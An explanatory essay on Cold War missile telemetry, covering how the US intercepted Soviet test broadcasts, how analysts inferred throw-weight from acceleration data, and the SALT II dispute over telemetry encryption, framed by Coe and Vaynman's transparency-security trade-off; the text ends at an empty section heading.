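# Missile telemetry encryption disputes in SALT II and START verification

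## Missile flight tests, telemetry and the treaties that relied on it

Telemetry is the measurements that a missile's instruments radio to the ground during flight. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union test-fired large numbers of long-range missiles, and each recorded the other's telemetry, which helped it judge the threat it faced. From the 1970s the recordings also helped them check compliance with treaties on strategic arms, the long-range missiles and bombers that carry nuclear warheads.

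Treaty verification made missile telemetry a diplomatic issue. A country that can read a missile's telemetry can work out whether the missile exceeds a size limit, but it can also learn how well the missile performs, what went wrong in the flight and how quickly its designers are progressing. Encrypting the telemetry so that only the testing side can read it hides all of this. From the late 1970s, American and Soviet officials argued over how much telemetry a state bound by a treaty could encrypt. People now planning agreements on artificial intelligence face much the same question about training records and computer logs.

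### Why a test missile broadcasts

A long-range missile on a test flight burns its engines for a few minutes, coasts through space and lands thousands of kilometres away, and its engineers recover very little of it. Brandwein, in *Telemetry Analysis*, a CIA article that the agency released in 1994, explains that designers must rely on telemetry once the cable between missile and launch pad falls away. They need it during the flight as well as afterwards. For example, range staff may have to destroy a missile that strays off course, as Bernard (2004) notes in *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story*, a history for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

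Missile telemetry starts with transducers, devices that turn a physical quantity into an electrical signal. A typical missile has them in the propellant tanks, at the pump inlets, in the thrust chamber, on the turbine and inside the autopilot, where they measure pressure, liquid level, turning speed, temperature, vibration and acceleration. The missile combines their readings into one signal with many channels instead of carrying a separate radio for each transducer. The first Soviet missile telemetry that the Americans recorded had 16 channels, and another signal, recorded a month later, had 48. Both used pulse position modulation, in which the timing of each short pulse represents the size of a reading.

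Equipment on the ground sorts the pulses back into channels and draws each channel as a line on a strip of paper. A flat line may represent the fuel level in a tank the engine has not drawn from. A sudden step may be a heater switching on, and a steady slope may be a battery running down. Brandwein points out that to interpret the strips, engineers also need a key that matches each line to an instrument, and calibrations that convert the height of a line into units of pressure or temperature. The testing side has both, but a foreign listener must infer them from the laws of physics and knowledge of its own country's missiles.

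### Listening from outside the Soviet Union

Telemetry signals travelled roughly in straight lines, so a station could normally pick them up only while the missile was above the station's horizon. The Soviet Union launched from deep inside its own territory, which made the signals harder to intercept. It tested shorter-range missiles from Kapustin Yar, near the lower Volga, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly more than 5,500 kilometres, from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. But ballistic missiles climb far above the atmosphere, and at that height stations in Turkey, Iran and Pakistan could pick up their signals. The re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, came down on the Kamchatka peninsula, close enough for their signals to be received on Shemya, an American island at the western end of the Aleutians. The stations usually missed the start of a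 flight. They picked up signals from a missile on its pad only on rare occasions, when the atmosphere ducted the signal along the ground.

In 1954 a CIA officer argued that sites in Turkey could probably intercept Soviet telemetry. The following year, US Army operators at Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, began searching for a radio signal that they believed guided Soviet missiles. They never found it, but on 20 June 1956 the Americans made their first telemetry intercept, from a short-range missile fired at Kapustin Yar. On Shemya, an Army sergeant named Clampett set up a receiving station in an unused building, which became "Fort Clampett". On 30 January 1958, Army operators on the island recorded the first telemetry from a Soviet ICBM coming down on Kamchatka. By Bernard's count, telemetry interception detected 18 Soviet missile and space events in 1956 and 91 in 1959.

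For most of the 1950s the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the CIA each ran their own interception, and in Bernard's judgment they coordinated little at best and competed at worst. A 1959 Defense Department directive put NSA in charge of the military effort. The CIA had its own post in northern Iran, set up in 1956 at a hunting palace of the Shah. Bernard's shorter public history, *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (2016), describes the later system, in which DEF/SMAC, a joint centre of NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, alerted collectors to coming tests and coordinated their work from 1964.

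The United States collected Soviet missile telemetry from land, sea and air. By the early 1970s NSA had a network of ground stations. In 1967 the station on Shemya had received a purpose-built collection system with horn antennas that could follow a missile across the sky. Two converted range ships, the *General H.H. Arnold* and the *General Hoyt S. Vandenberg*, sailed into the Pacific several times a year when the Americans expected a Soviet ICBM test. From 1961 Navy crews flew modified EA-3B aircraft from Shemya while Army operators worked the telemetry receivers. The role of satellites is less clear. Bernard lists overhead collectors among the sources of telemetry but does not describe them, and the early signals satellites he names, GRAB and POPPY, collected Soviet radar emissions.

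Operators in the field recorded the signals on magnetic tape and sent the tapes to NSA's processing centre in Washington. Analysts there and elsewhere then had to establish that a signal was telemetry, connect it with a particular test, guess the test's purpose, and match each channel to the right measurement. According to Bernard, they wanted to learn about a missile's engines, fuel, payload, range, guidance, accuracy, re-entry system and reliability, as well as what problems the developers had run into and how quickly the programme was moving. Telemetry alone could not answer all these questions, so the analysts combined it with radar, infrared and optical observations.

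Verifying a treaty requires only some of the information in telemetry recordings. A missile's range and lifting power bear on the limits that negotiators came to write, but the recordings also disclose its reliability, its faults and the pace of the programme, which are mostly irrelevant to those limits. Such details are surplus information, meaning anything the evidence reveals beyond whether a state is complying, and a state has reason to guard them even when it is keeping all its commitments.

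### SALT I and national technical means

The United States initially sought arms limits verified by on-site inspection. In 1964 it proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers that would have required extensive inspections, and Moscow rejected it, purportedly for that reason. Sidney Graybeal, who took part in the later talks, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet inferiority in strategic weapons at the time was probably another main reason. His testimony appears in *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing that became public six weeks later. He also told the senators that the Soviets regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up.

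Around 1966 American planners shifted from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, meaning silos in the ground and tubes on submarines, because launchers are much easier to count from a distance. The United States could monitor them by national technical means, the satellites, radars, listening posts, ships and aircraft that a state uses to observe another from outside. On 26 May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, together called SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers. Neither side could start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and the Soviet Union could have at most 950 launchers on submarines. Neither agreement provided for inspectors.

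In Article V of the Interim Agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means. Existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul did not count as concealment.

The text did not define national technical means or deliberate concealment, and it did not mention telemetry. Bernard thought the drafters had probably left national technical means undefined on purpose. Graybeal thought they had been smart not to be too specific. He argued that a precise limit invites the other side to design around it, while general language leaves more room to challenge whatever it does next. Listing the telemetry channels that Americans needed would also have put intelligence sources and methods at risk.

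That argument is fair as a guide to making complaints but weaker as a way of settling them, because a state accused of hiding a measurement can always reply that the measurement has no bearing on the treaty. Under a freeze on launchers, that reply was plausible, since counting silos does not require reading a missile's telemetry. Press articles in the 1970s charged that the Soviets had violated SALT I by encoding their test broadcasts. In a July 1979 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing, the State Department answered that encoding would be inconsistent with the agreement if it impeded verification, and that the government had not considered it to have done so.

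### The Standing Consultative Commission

Complaints about compliance went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty had provided for and the two governments established by a memorandum of 21 December 1972. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers as needed, and the two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. They could discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", exchange information voluntarily, and work out procedures, such as those for dismantling old silos. No third party could settle a dispute, so if the two sides disagreed, they could only keep talking or refer the matter to higher levels of government.

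The proceedings were private, and the commission could publish them only if both commissioners agreed. Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, valued this privacy because it let the two sides clear up an odd observation before outsiders called it a violation. His successor, Robert Buchheim, acknowledged that the privacy conflicted with the American preference for openness, but pointed out that congressional committees were told of any specific understandings. The Soviets complained when American newspapers reported on the commission's work.

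In two early disputes over concealment, where the evidence was visible from above, the accused side gave way without admitting a breach. In early 1977 the Americans noticed a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range and objected that it could hide a change in the silo's dimensions. The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement applied, but later removed the net. The Soviets also objected to the prefabricated shelters, of about 2,700 square feet, that the Americans put over Minuteman silos during construction work. The United States maintained that the shelters were there to keep off the weather, but it cut their size by almost half and stopped using them in May 1979.

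The SS-19 case was harder because the problem lay in the agreement itself. The Interim Agreement barred each side from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, but the Soviets had refused to accept a numerical definition of "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light one then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. The Soviets later began to deploy the SS-19, a light missile larger than its predecessors. The United States raised the matter in early 1975 but could not allege a violation. Graybeal concluded that unilateral statements do not bind the Soviets and that both sides must agree on what they are limiting. He was right, but that conclusion fits poorly with his preference for a vague rule on concealment.

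He also foresaw that telemetry would be among the most dangerous subjects the commission could discuss. If the United States protested that a channel had gone silent, it would reveal that it had been reading the channel and needed it. He believed that Soviet uncertainty about what the Americans could monitor was one of the best deterrents to cheating, and that a careless complaint would remove some of that uncertainty.

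### The treaties after SALT I

SALT II dealt with the SS-19 problem by using two weights to separate light missiles from heavy ones. Launch-weight is the weight of the whole missile at launch. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys or other penetration aids. Satellite photographs show neither weight directly, but analysts can estimate throw-weight from telemetry that records the missile's acceleration. Telemetry therefore mattered far more to SALT II than to the launcher freeze, and the negotiators included a specific rule on encryption in the treaty.

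President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, it limited each side to a total of 2,400 ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, no more than 1,320 of which could carry several independently aimed warheads. It also restricted new types of missile. The treaty never entered into force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay considering it. Both governments said they would observe its terms as long as the other did, but President Reagan ended the US commitment on 26 May 1986.

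The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying up to 6,000 warheads, as counted under agreed rules, and was in force from 5 December 1994 until December 2009. The treaty added other checks to listening from outside. *START* (1991), a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, lists data exchanges, a ban on withholding telemetry, twelve types of on-site inspection and exhibition, and permanent monitoring at the plants that assembled mobile ICBMs.

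The United States and Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but did not limit throw-weight. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), published by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation on the day of signing, said that telemetry was "not needed to verify compliance" but that the two countries would periodically exchange it anyway.

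## What one recorded test flight proves and what else it reveals

SALT II limited a missile's throw-weight, the number of re-entry vehicles it could release and how far a modified missile could differ from the original. Observers could check these limits only by monitoring missiles in flight, so an American analyst would use a tape of a Soviet test to answer specific questions about them. The same tape also held much information unrelated to the treaty.

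### Limits that needed flight data

Most of SALT II's technical detail is in the agreed statements and common understandings that Carter and Brezhnev signed with its articles, reprinted in *SALT II Text* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 1979). Article IV allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. A missile counted as a new type if it differed from those flown by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or in the kind of propellant (liquid or solid) in any stage, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent.

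Exemptions let testers fly an existing missile with fewer re-entry vehicles or decoys than usual, and with less propellant to match, even if its weight then fell by more than 5 percent. An analyst who saw throw-weight drop by a tenth therefore had to work out what the testers had left off before calling the flight a breach.

The rules for the one new missile that each side could develop applied across a long series of tests. Designers had to keep the number of stages and the kind of propellant from the first launch, but they could vary size and weight at first. Those values became fixed at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came earlier, and later missiles had to stay within 5 percent of them. Over the last twelve launches of the series, each value could vary by no more than 10 percent. An analyst might suspect a violation of this rule from one intercepted flight,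 but needed recordings of several flights to confirm it.

SALT II defined heavy missiles by comparison with existing ones. A missile was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed, and neither side could build anything heavier than the heaviest heavy one. The treaty named the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile and the SS-18 as the heaviest of all. It gave no figures for the weight of either, so the Americans had to estimate the weights of these two missiles as well as that of any missile they compared with them.

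SALT II limited each existing type of ICBM to the largest number of re-entry vehicles it had already carried in tests, which was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The permitted new ICBM could carry no more than ten, and a submarine-launched missile no more than fourteen. A tester might have got round these caps by rehearsing extra releases without letting anything go, so each time a missile aimed and went through the motions of a release counted towards the cap, whether or not a re-entry vehicle left it. Decoy releases did not count as long as the missile carried them out differently from re-entry vehicle releases.

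For existing missiles with one re-entry vehicle and a device for aiming it, another rule required the re-entry vehicle to weigh at least 50 percent of the throw-weight. The treaty does not explain the figure, but it may have been chosen to leave no room for a second vehicle of the same weight, since the rest of the throw-weight had to include the aiming device. A missile tested with a small re-entry vehicle and spare lifting power could have been switched to several warheads later.

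### From acceleration to weight

To check these limits, an analyst first had to find the right channel in a poor recording. Bernard quotes a member of NSA's research organisation who called raw telemetry "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented". Acceleration is one of the easier measurements to recognise, because it climbs as the tanks empty, falls to zero when a stage burns out and jumps when the next one ignites. The reading while the missile coasts gives the zero point of the scale. Radar can help to set the rest of the scale, since the acceleration added up over a burn, after an allowance for gravity, has to match the speed the missile gained.

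An accelerometer on board registers the push of the engine but not the pull of gravity, which acts equally on the instrument and on the missile around it. Above the atmosphere, where there is almost no drag, the reading *a* is the engine's thrust *F* divided by the missile's mass *m*:

*a* = *F* / *m*, and therefore 1/*a* = *m* / *F*

If thrust is constant, the engine burns propellant at a steady rate, so the missile's mass and 1/*a* both fall linearly. Thrust equals the propellant burnt per second multiplied by the exhaust velocity *v*, roughly the speed at which gas leaves the nozzle, so 1/*a* falls by 1/*v* each second. An analyst who plots 1/*a* against time can read the exhaust velocity from the slope.

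As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a dispensing mechanism has separated from the last stage with its re-entry vehicles and is firing its own small engine. Its acceleration rises from 1.923 to 2.00 metres per second squared in 50 seconds, so 1/*a* falls from 0.520 to 0.500, or by 0.0004 per second. The exhaust velocity is the inverse of that rate, 2,500 metres per second. The method's first result is therefore a measure of the engine's efficiency, which SALT II did not limit.

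The weight is still unknown, because a payload twice as heavy with an engine producing twice the thrust would give the same line. To find it, the analyst also needs either the thrust or the fuel flow. If the thrust is 10 kilonewtons, the mass at 2.00 metres per second squared is 10,000 divided by 2.00, or 5,000 kilograms. If a flow channel shows the engine burning 4 kilograms a second, multiplying by the exhaust velocity gives the same 10 kilonewtons.

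An analyst who knows a tank's width and the density of the liquid in it can calculate fuel flow without a flowmeter, from how fast the level drops. One American official feared losing readings of this kind with the listening posts in Iran. Combustion chamber pressure also helps, since thrust rises and falls with it and a steady reading supports the assumption that thrust is constant. Solid-fuel motors sometimes burn unsteadily, which bends the line of 1/*a* so that its slope no longer gives the exhaust velocity directly.

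### A release, and the error in its weight

Suppose the mechanism releases a re-entry vehicle while its engine keeps burning, and the acceleration jumps from 2.00 to 2.08 metres per second squared. With thrust unchanged, the mass must have fallen to 2.00/2.08 of its previous value, a loss of 3.8 percent. The mass before release was 5,000 kilograms, so the re-entry vehicle weighs about 192 kilograms. Adding the 200 kilograms of propellant burnt since separation to the 5,000 gives the mass of the whole payload, or throw-weight, as 5,200 kilograms. If a real mechanism shut its engine down before each release, the analyst would have to compare the burns before and after the release.

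The thrust is the weakest part of the calculation. If the analyst takes it to be 11 kilonewtons when it is 10, every mass comes out 10 percent too high. The re-entry vehicle seems to weigh 212 kilograms instead of 192, and the throw-weight seems to be 5,720 kilograms instead of 5,200. That 520-kilogram error is twice SALT II's 5 percent tolerance, which would be 260 kilograms on that payload. The analyst could report a new type of missile that doesn't exist or, with an error in the other direction, miss a real one.

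The mistake in the thrust doesn't change the 3.8 percent loss, because thrust cancels out when one mass is divided by the other. This made the 50 percent rule easier to check than the 5 percent tolerance. At steady thrust, a payload that loses at least half its weight should at least double its acceleration, and an analyst can see that without knowing any of the weights.

Senator Gordon Humphrey, who opposed the treaty, argued in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980) that the tolerance was unworkable because the United States could not verify changes of 5 percent from a baseline it knew only to within 10 percent. He added that the SS-19 had reportedly first flown in early 1973, but American intelligence could not confidently estimate its size and throw-weight until early 1975.

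Humphrey's figures concerned the volume of Soviet missiles, for which SALT II set no separate tolerance. A missile that grew by 5 percent in both length and diameter would gain nearly 16 percent in volume, though it would normally also exceed the limit on launch-weight. His argument also treats the errors in the two measurements as independent. If an old missile and its modified version share an engine, a wrong value for thrust inflates both weights by the same proportion, and an analyst can still detect a change of a few percent between them. This does not help with a missile that has a new engine, so his objection stands for the five new Soviet ICBMs he was worried about.

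Launch-weight was harder to determine. The method works for any stage whose burn can be recorded, but American stations usually missed the beginning of a Soviet flight, when the first stage was burning and the missile was close to its full weight. An analyst would have to estimate the first stage's weight from its size and add it to the weight of the later stages.

### What each group of channels adds

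A tape held many measurements besides acceleration. The table groups the main channels by the SALT II limit each helped to check and lists what else they revealed.

| Channels | SALT II limit | Surplus information |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Throw-weight; the single re-entry vehicle's share of it; number of release manoeuvres | Exhaust velocity, burn times, speed at engine cut-off |
| Fuel flow, tank levels, chamber pressure | Launch-weight and throw-weight, by giving the scale in kilograms; liquid or solid propellant | Pump and engine faults, unused fuel, room for more range |
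| Staging events | Number of stages | Failed separations, reliability, progress from test to test |
| Guidance and control | Number of release manoeuvres | Quality of the instruments, steering corrections, accuracy |
| Re-entry vehicle | Number and weight of re-entry vehicles | Heat-shield performance, stability in the atmosphere, accuracy |

Every row of the table contains surplus information. Of the twelve questions about Soviet missiles that Bernard lists in his 2016 history, only about five relate fairly directly to SALT II. Analysts had been asking all twelve long before the treaty, and they had no reason to stop when some of the answers also became useful for verifying it.

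Accuracy is the clearest case of surplus information. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) does not limit accuracy in any of its nineteen articles, yet accuracy largely decides whether a missile can destroy an enemy missile in its silo. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving a warhead's miss distance threatens a silo as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. When Humphrey warned that the strategic balance was turning against the United States, he cited both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and their number of warheads.

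Guidance channels contain much of what an outsider would need to judge a missile's accuracy. They record how the steering system responded in flight and how close the missile came to its planned speed when the engine stopped. An error of one metre per second at that moment moves an ICBM's point of impact by several kilometres. An outsider could learn something about accuracy without telemetry, for example by tracking re-entry vehicles with radar to see how widely they scattered. But radar would not show which component had caused a miss, and that information would be useful to the other side's designers.

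A tester could therefore encrypt much of the guidance data without hindering checks on throw-weight. It could not have encrypted all of it as easily, because SALT II also limited the number of release manoeuvres, and guidance data help to show when one takes place. Acceleration data are harder to separate, because the readings that give throw-weight also give the engine's efficiency and the missile's speed at cut-off. START I later required an acceleration profile for every flight test, so the two governments accepted disclosing this extra information in order to check throw-weight.

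### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory on this difficulty. They note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output, and argue that rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to it. The usual explanation for why they do not is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival monitor its weapons, and they set out to explain why states refuse to allow this.

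In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. The first state decides in each round whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in new arms. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it does not succeed at once, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and this saving, *S*, is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw as a punishment. *G* is how much better off the first state would be with the new arms than if it were caught and punished, and *δ*, a number below 1, discounts the future. The first state has no reason to cheat if

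*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, either because the other state detects the work or because the finished weapons become known. The right side is what it can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying. The larger *G* is, the higher *τ* must be for the deal to hold. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum *τ* the transparency requirement. It helps explain why a ban on a weapon needs closer monitoring than a generous ceiling, because a few hidden weapons would make less difference under the ceiling.

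The model also sets a maximum level of openness. Monitoring may show the watching state where its rival is weak, which improves its prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learnt than to keep the deal. Its rival foresees this and will not open up that far. Coe and Vaynman call this the security requirement. A deal that depends on cooperative monitoring is possible only if the minimum for transparency is below the maximum for security. In the model, if openness carried no such risk, the two sides could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

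Coe and Vaynman test the theory on several historical cases. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Inspections might have made those limits workable. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty did not want other countries to know. In Iraq, inspectors searching for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors because he feared a coup, although he had no banned weapons left to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had banned weapons.

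The Iraqi case bears on encryption because concealment looks the same from outside whatever the motive. A state that encrypts telemetry to protect its guidance secrets produces the same unreadable signal as one hiding an illegal missile. A government monitoring the tests will tend to conclude that both are cheating if it ignores the trade-off.

Coe and Vaynman's most instructive case for telemetry is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles in the late 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept such inspections of its own sites. In the second round of talks it proposed permanent monitoring of a single production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles. Coe and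 Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The same case also shows a weakness in the theory. It is hard to measure how severe a trade-off is independently of what officials say about it, and officials who dislike a treaty have reason to exaggerate. The inspections on offer had become narrower, but Coe and Vaynman trace the Soviet change of mind largely to a change of opinion among Soviet political leaders. They concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets, so inspections seemed less dangerous.

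### Listening without consent

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman examines how the method of monitoring affects the trade-off, a question the earlier article had treated only briefly. She argues that a state gives up nothing new when its rival verifies an agreement by means the rival already uses without consent. Satellites, for example, photograph military bases whether or not there is a treaty. Agreements that rely on such unilateral monitoring therefore avoid the trade-off.

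American stations had recorded telemetry from Soviet missiles since 1956 without asking permission, but they could read it only as long as the Soviets did not encrypt it. A state that can encrypt its telemetry gives something up when it promises not to. Coe and Vaynman count carrying out an activity openly as a form of cooperation, alongside admitting inspectors and reporting data. SALT II's rule on encryption was a concession of this kind, although it required no visits or exchange of documents.

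Vaynman identifies two other ways in which technology affects the trade-off. Better concealment, such as cheap encryption, makes agreements less likely because states then need more intrusive monitoring to be sure of compliance. What she calls demonstrable control makes agreements more likely. It means that the two sides can fix in advance what a monitoring tool collects, and the inspected state can confirm that it collects nothing else. The INF sensor came close to this, and so do the "information barriers" that researchers have designed for inspecting nuclear warheads, which hide secret design details while letting the inspector draw a conclusion.

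A listening post offers no such control. The tester does not know which signals the other side receives or how well its analysts understand them, and the listener cannot explain without compromising its methods. Only the tester could control the telemetry, by choosing which channels to encrypt, and the listener would then have to trust that the right ones had been left open. The two sides' interests also differed, because each knew its own missiles and was guessing about the other's.

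Vaynman also accepts that control has limits. She calls the trade-off immutable when the same information both proves compliance and exposes a weakness, such as a list of military bases that would double as a list of targets. By that standard, most guidance data are extra information that a better arrangement could leave out, but the trade-off is immutable for an acceleration record, which cannot show throw-weight without also showing something of how well the missile performs.

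### Other explanations, and the question of enforcement

Some scholars think domestic politics matters more than secrets. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block an agreement only because the trade-off prevents the other side from offering inspections that would satisfy them. They answer historians who stress American hopes of nuclear superiority by arguing that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it by agreement, at lower cost than through an arms race. That reply depends on both sides expecting the same outcome from an arms race. Two governments that each expect to win could not strike such a bargain, and the model excludes this case by assuming that both know everything except whether the other is secretly arming.

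Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role in her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*. According to New Books Network's summary, it argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between rivals possible, and helps explain why some agreements rely on intrusive verification and others on very little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) focuses on technology instead. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and the harder the two are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

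The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, is more critical of the whole approach. It doubts that hostile states will limit weapons that they consider critical to their political goals. It also complains that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The first claim is too sweeping for the model to answer fully, though Coe and Vaynman would say that even a hostile state may prefer a well-monitored deal to an expensive race. The second claim challenges their inequality's assumption that the watching state will actually withdraw *S* if it detects cheating. If it doesn't, a higher chance of detection does little to deter a cheater.

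Humphrey had made much the same complaint in 1980. He thought the main problems with verification were in analysis and enforcement, more than in collecting intelligence. By his account, three questions about Soviet compliance had taken seven years, three years and two and a half years to resolve after detection, and the United States had given way on every significant one. Some of that delay may have come from the need to protect intelligence sources. Vaynman cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson which found that states hesitate to disclose a violation when doing so would reveal how they detected it. Graybeal had feared that a complaint about a silent telemetry channel would do this. Humphrey's verdict was still too harsh as a general rule, since the Soviets had removed the net over their test silo after an American complaint in 1977. But the net was clearly visible to satellites,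 so objecting to it revealed little about American intelligence methods.

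## The SS-18 tests of 1978 and the wording of SALT II's encryption rule

In July 1977 American officials planned to seek a ban in SALT II on every method of withholding telemetry, but the treaty that Carter signed in June 1979 prohibited withholding it only when this "impedes verification". Between those dates, the Soviet Union encrypted telemetry on at least three flights of the SS-18, its largest missile, and the two governments argued over those flights as well as the treaty's wording.

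### The American plan for a total ban

The first American complaints about encoded telemetry came under SALT I. According to a press article, *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, the United States twice raised serious questions after finding that the Soviets had encrypted data from ICBM tests, and took the issue to the Standing Consultative Commission. Washington did not charge a violation, because it did not think the encoding had impeded its checks on the launcher freeze.

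SALT II was going to limit the missiles themselves. In July 1977 senior officials met at the White House to prepare the American position. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, they decided to push for a ban on "all forms of telemetry denial", which covered both encryption and encapsulation (recording measurements on board and recovering them after the flight). Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reserved judgment on whether to propose this to the Soviets yet. The summary does not give his reason, and he later became the ban's strongest supporter.

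The officials also agreed to propose a very strict definition of a new type of missile, covering any missile with a new booster, a changed payload or a changed guidance system. Analysts would have needed to read guidance channels to check for guidance changes, so a ban on all encryption suited the definition. The definition that the two sides signed two years later omitted guidance, which left the Americans with a much weaker claim to the guidance data they wanted for judging accuracy.

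### The test of 29 July 1978

A year later the two sides were still arguing about what the treaty would limit. On 12 July 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva and offered a package on new and modernised missiles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks reprints the offer. Neither side would be allowed to add re-entry vehicles to an existing type of missile. Each could flight-test one new ICBM with at most ten re-entry vehicles, but could not deploy it before the end of 1985. The American definition of a new type would also restrict changes to individual stages and to the mechanism that releases re-entry vehicles. Gromyko thought the delegations should work out the definition. Vance's published reports of the two days of talks do not mention telemetry, although the United States could not have checked most of his package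 without it.

On 29 July, sixteen days after those talks ended, the Soviets tested an SS-18 and encoded part of its broadcast. Accounts differ on how much. The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979) reported that it was "much of the missile's telemetry". Kaiser's Washington Post article *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (1979), based on official sources, reported more narrowly that the Soviets had encoded the information from the re-entry vehicle of an SS-18 version with a single very large warhead. A test flight sent back more than 1,000 channels of information, and Kaiser's sources said that American intelligence had until then picked them up with relative ease.

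The difference between the two accounts matters for verification. If the Soviets encoded only the re-entry vehicle's channels, they hid mostly information that verification did not require, and analysts could still estimate throw-weight from the missile's acceleration. If they encoded much of the rest, they could have hidden the readings needed for that estimate.

One of Kaiser's sources suggested a motive unrelated to the treaty: the Soviets had been having trouble with that warhead. A design bureau would have good reason to hide a warhead's faults from the enemy regardless of the treaty talks. But the Americans could not rule out that the Soviets were practicing how to hide something the treaty would prohibit.

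### Turner and his critics

By 29 September the Americans had made a narrower proposal than the one they had planned in 1977. Zbigniew Brzezinski told Carter that day, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that the delegation in Geneva had proposed a common understanding under which neither side would deliberately deny telemetry, by encryption or other means, where this impeded verification. He suggested that Carter repeat the proposal to Gromyko and stress its importance. Critics later blamed Soviet bargaining for limiting the ban to cases where verification was impeded, but that condition was already in the American draft nearly three months before the December talks.

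Vance met Brezhnev and Gromyko in Moscow on 21–24 October, according to the State Department's *July–December 1978*, a guide to the diplomatic papers of those months. The guide quotes his later recollection that he bluntly told Gromyko the Soviets had missed an opportunity to conclude the treaty. He made no progress on encryption. Beecher (1978), in the Boston Globe report *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating*, cited officials who said the Soviets had rejected a written understanding on which test data could be scrambled.

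After that refusal Turner called for a total ban, arguing that without one the United States could not be confident that the Soviets were not cheating. Beecher's sources added that he had warned the White House that, if Moscow refused, he would feel bound to testify at the Senate's treaty hearings that SALT II would be immensely difficult to verify. This gave him unusual influence, because ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate and conservatives were already attacking the treaty over verification. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), published in June, had warned that a series of small violations could shift the military balance if neither side could independently check the other's compliance.

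According to The New York Times, some government aides charged that Turner had exaggerated the importance of the data for verification and so had hurt the chances of a treaty. Other agencies also doubted that a firm stand on encoding was worth much, but Turner had pressed Carter for one in several conversations.

Turner was right that some of SALT II's limits, above all the one on throw-weight, would be very hard to check without telemetry. But his critics had a good argument against a total ban on encryption, since much of the telemetry had no bearing on any limit in the treaty. Turner's agency had studied Soviet missiles through telemetry long before SALT, and a total ban would have protected that source of intelligence whether or not the treaty needed it. The newspaper accounts do not show whether this influenced him.

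### Why the Americans settled for less

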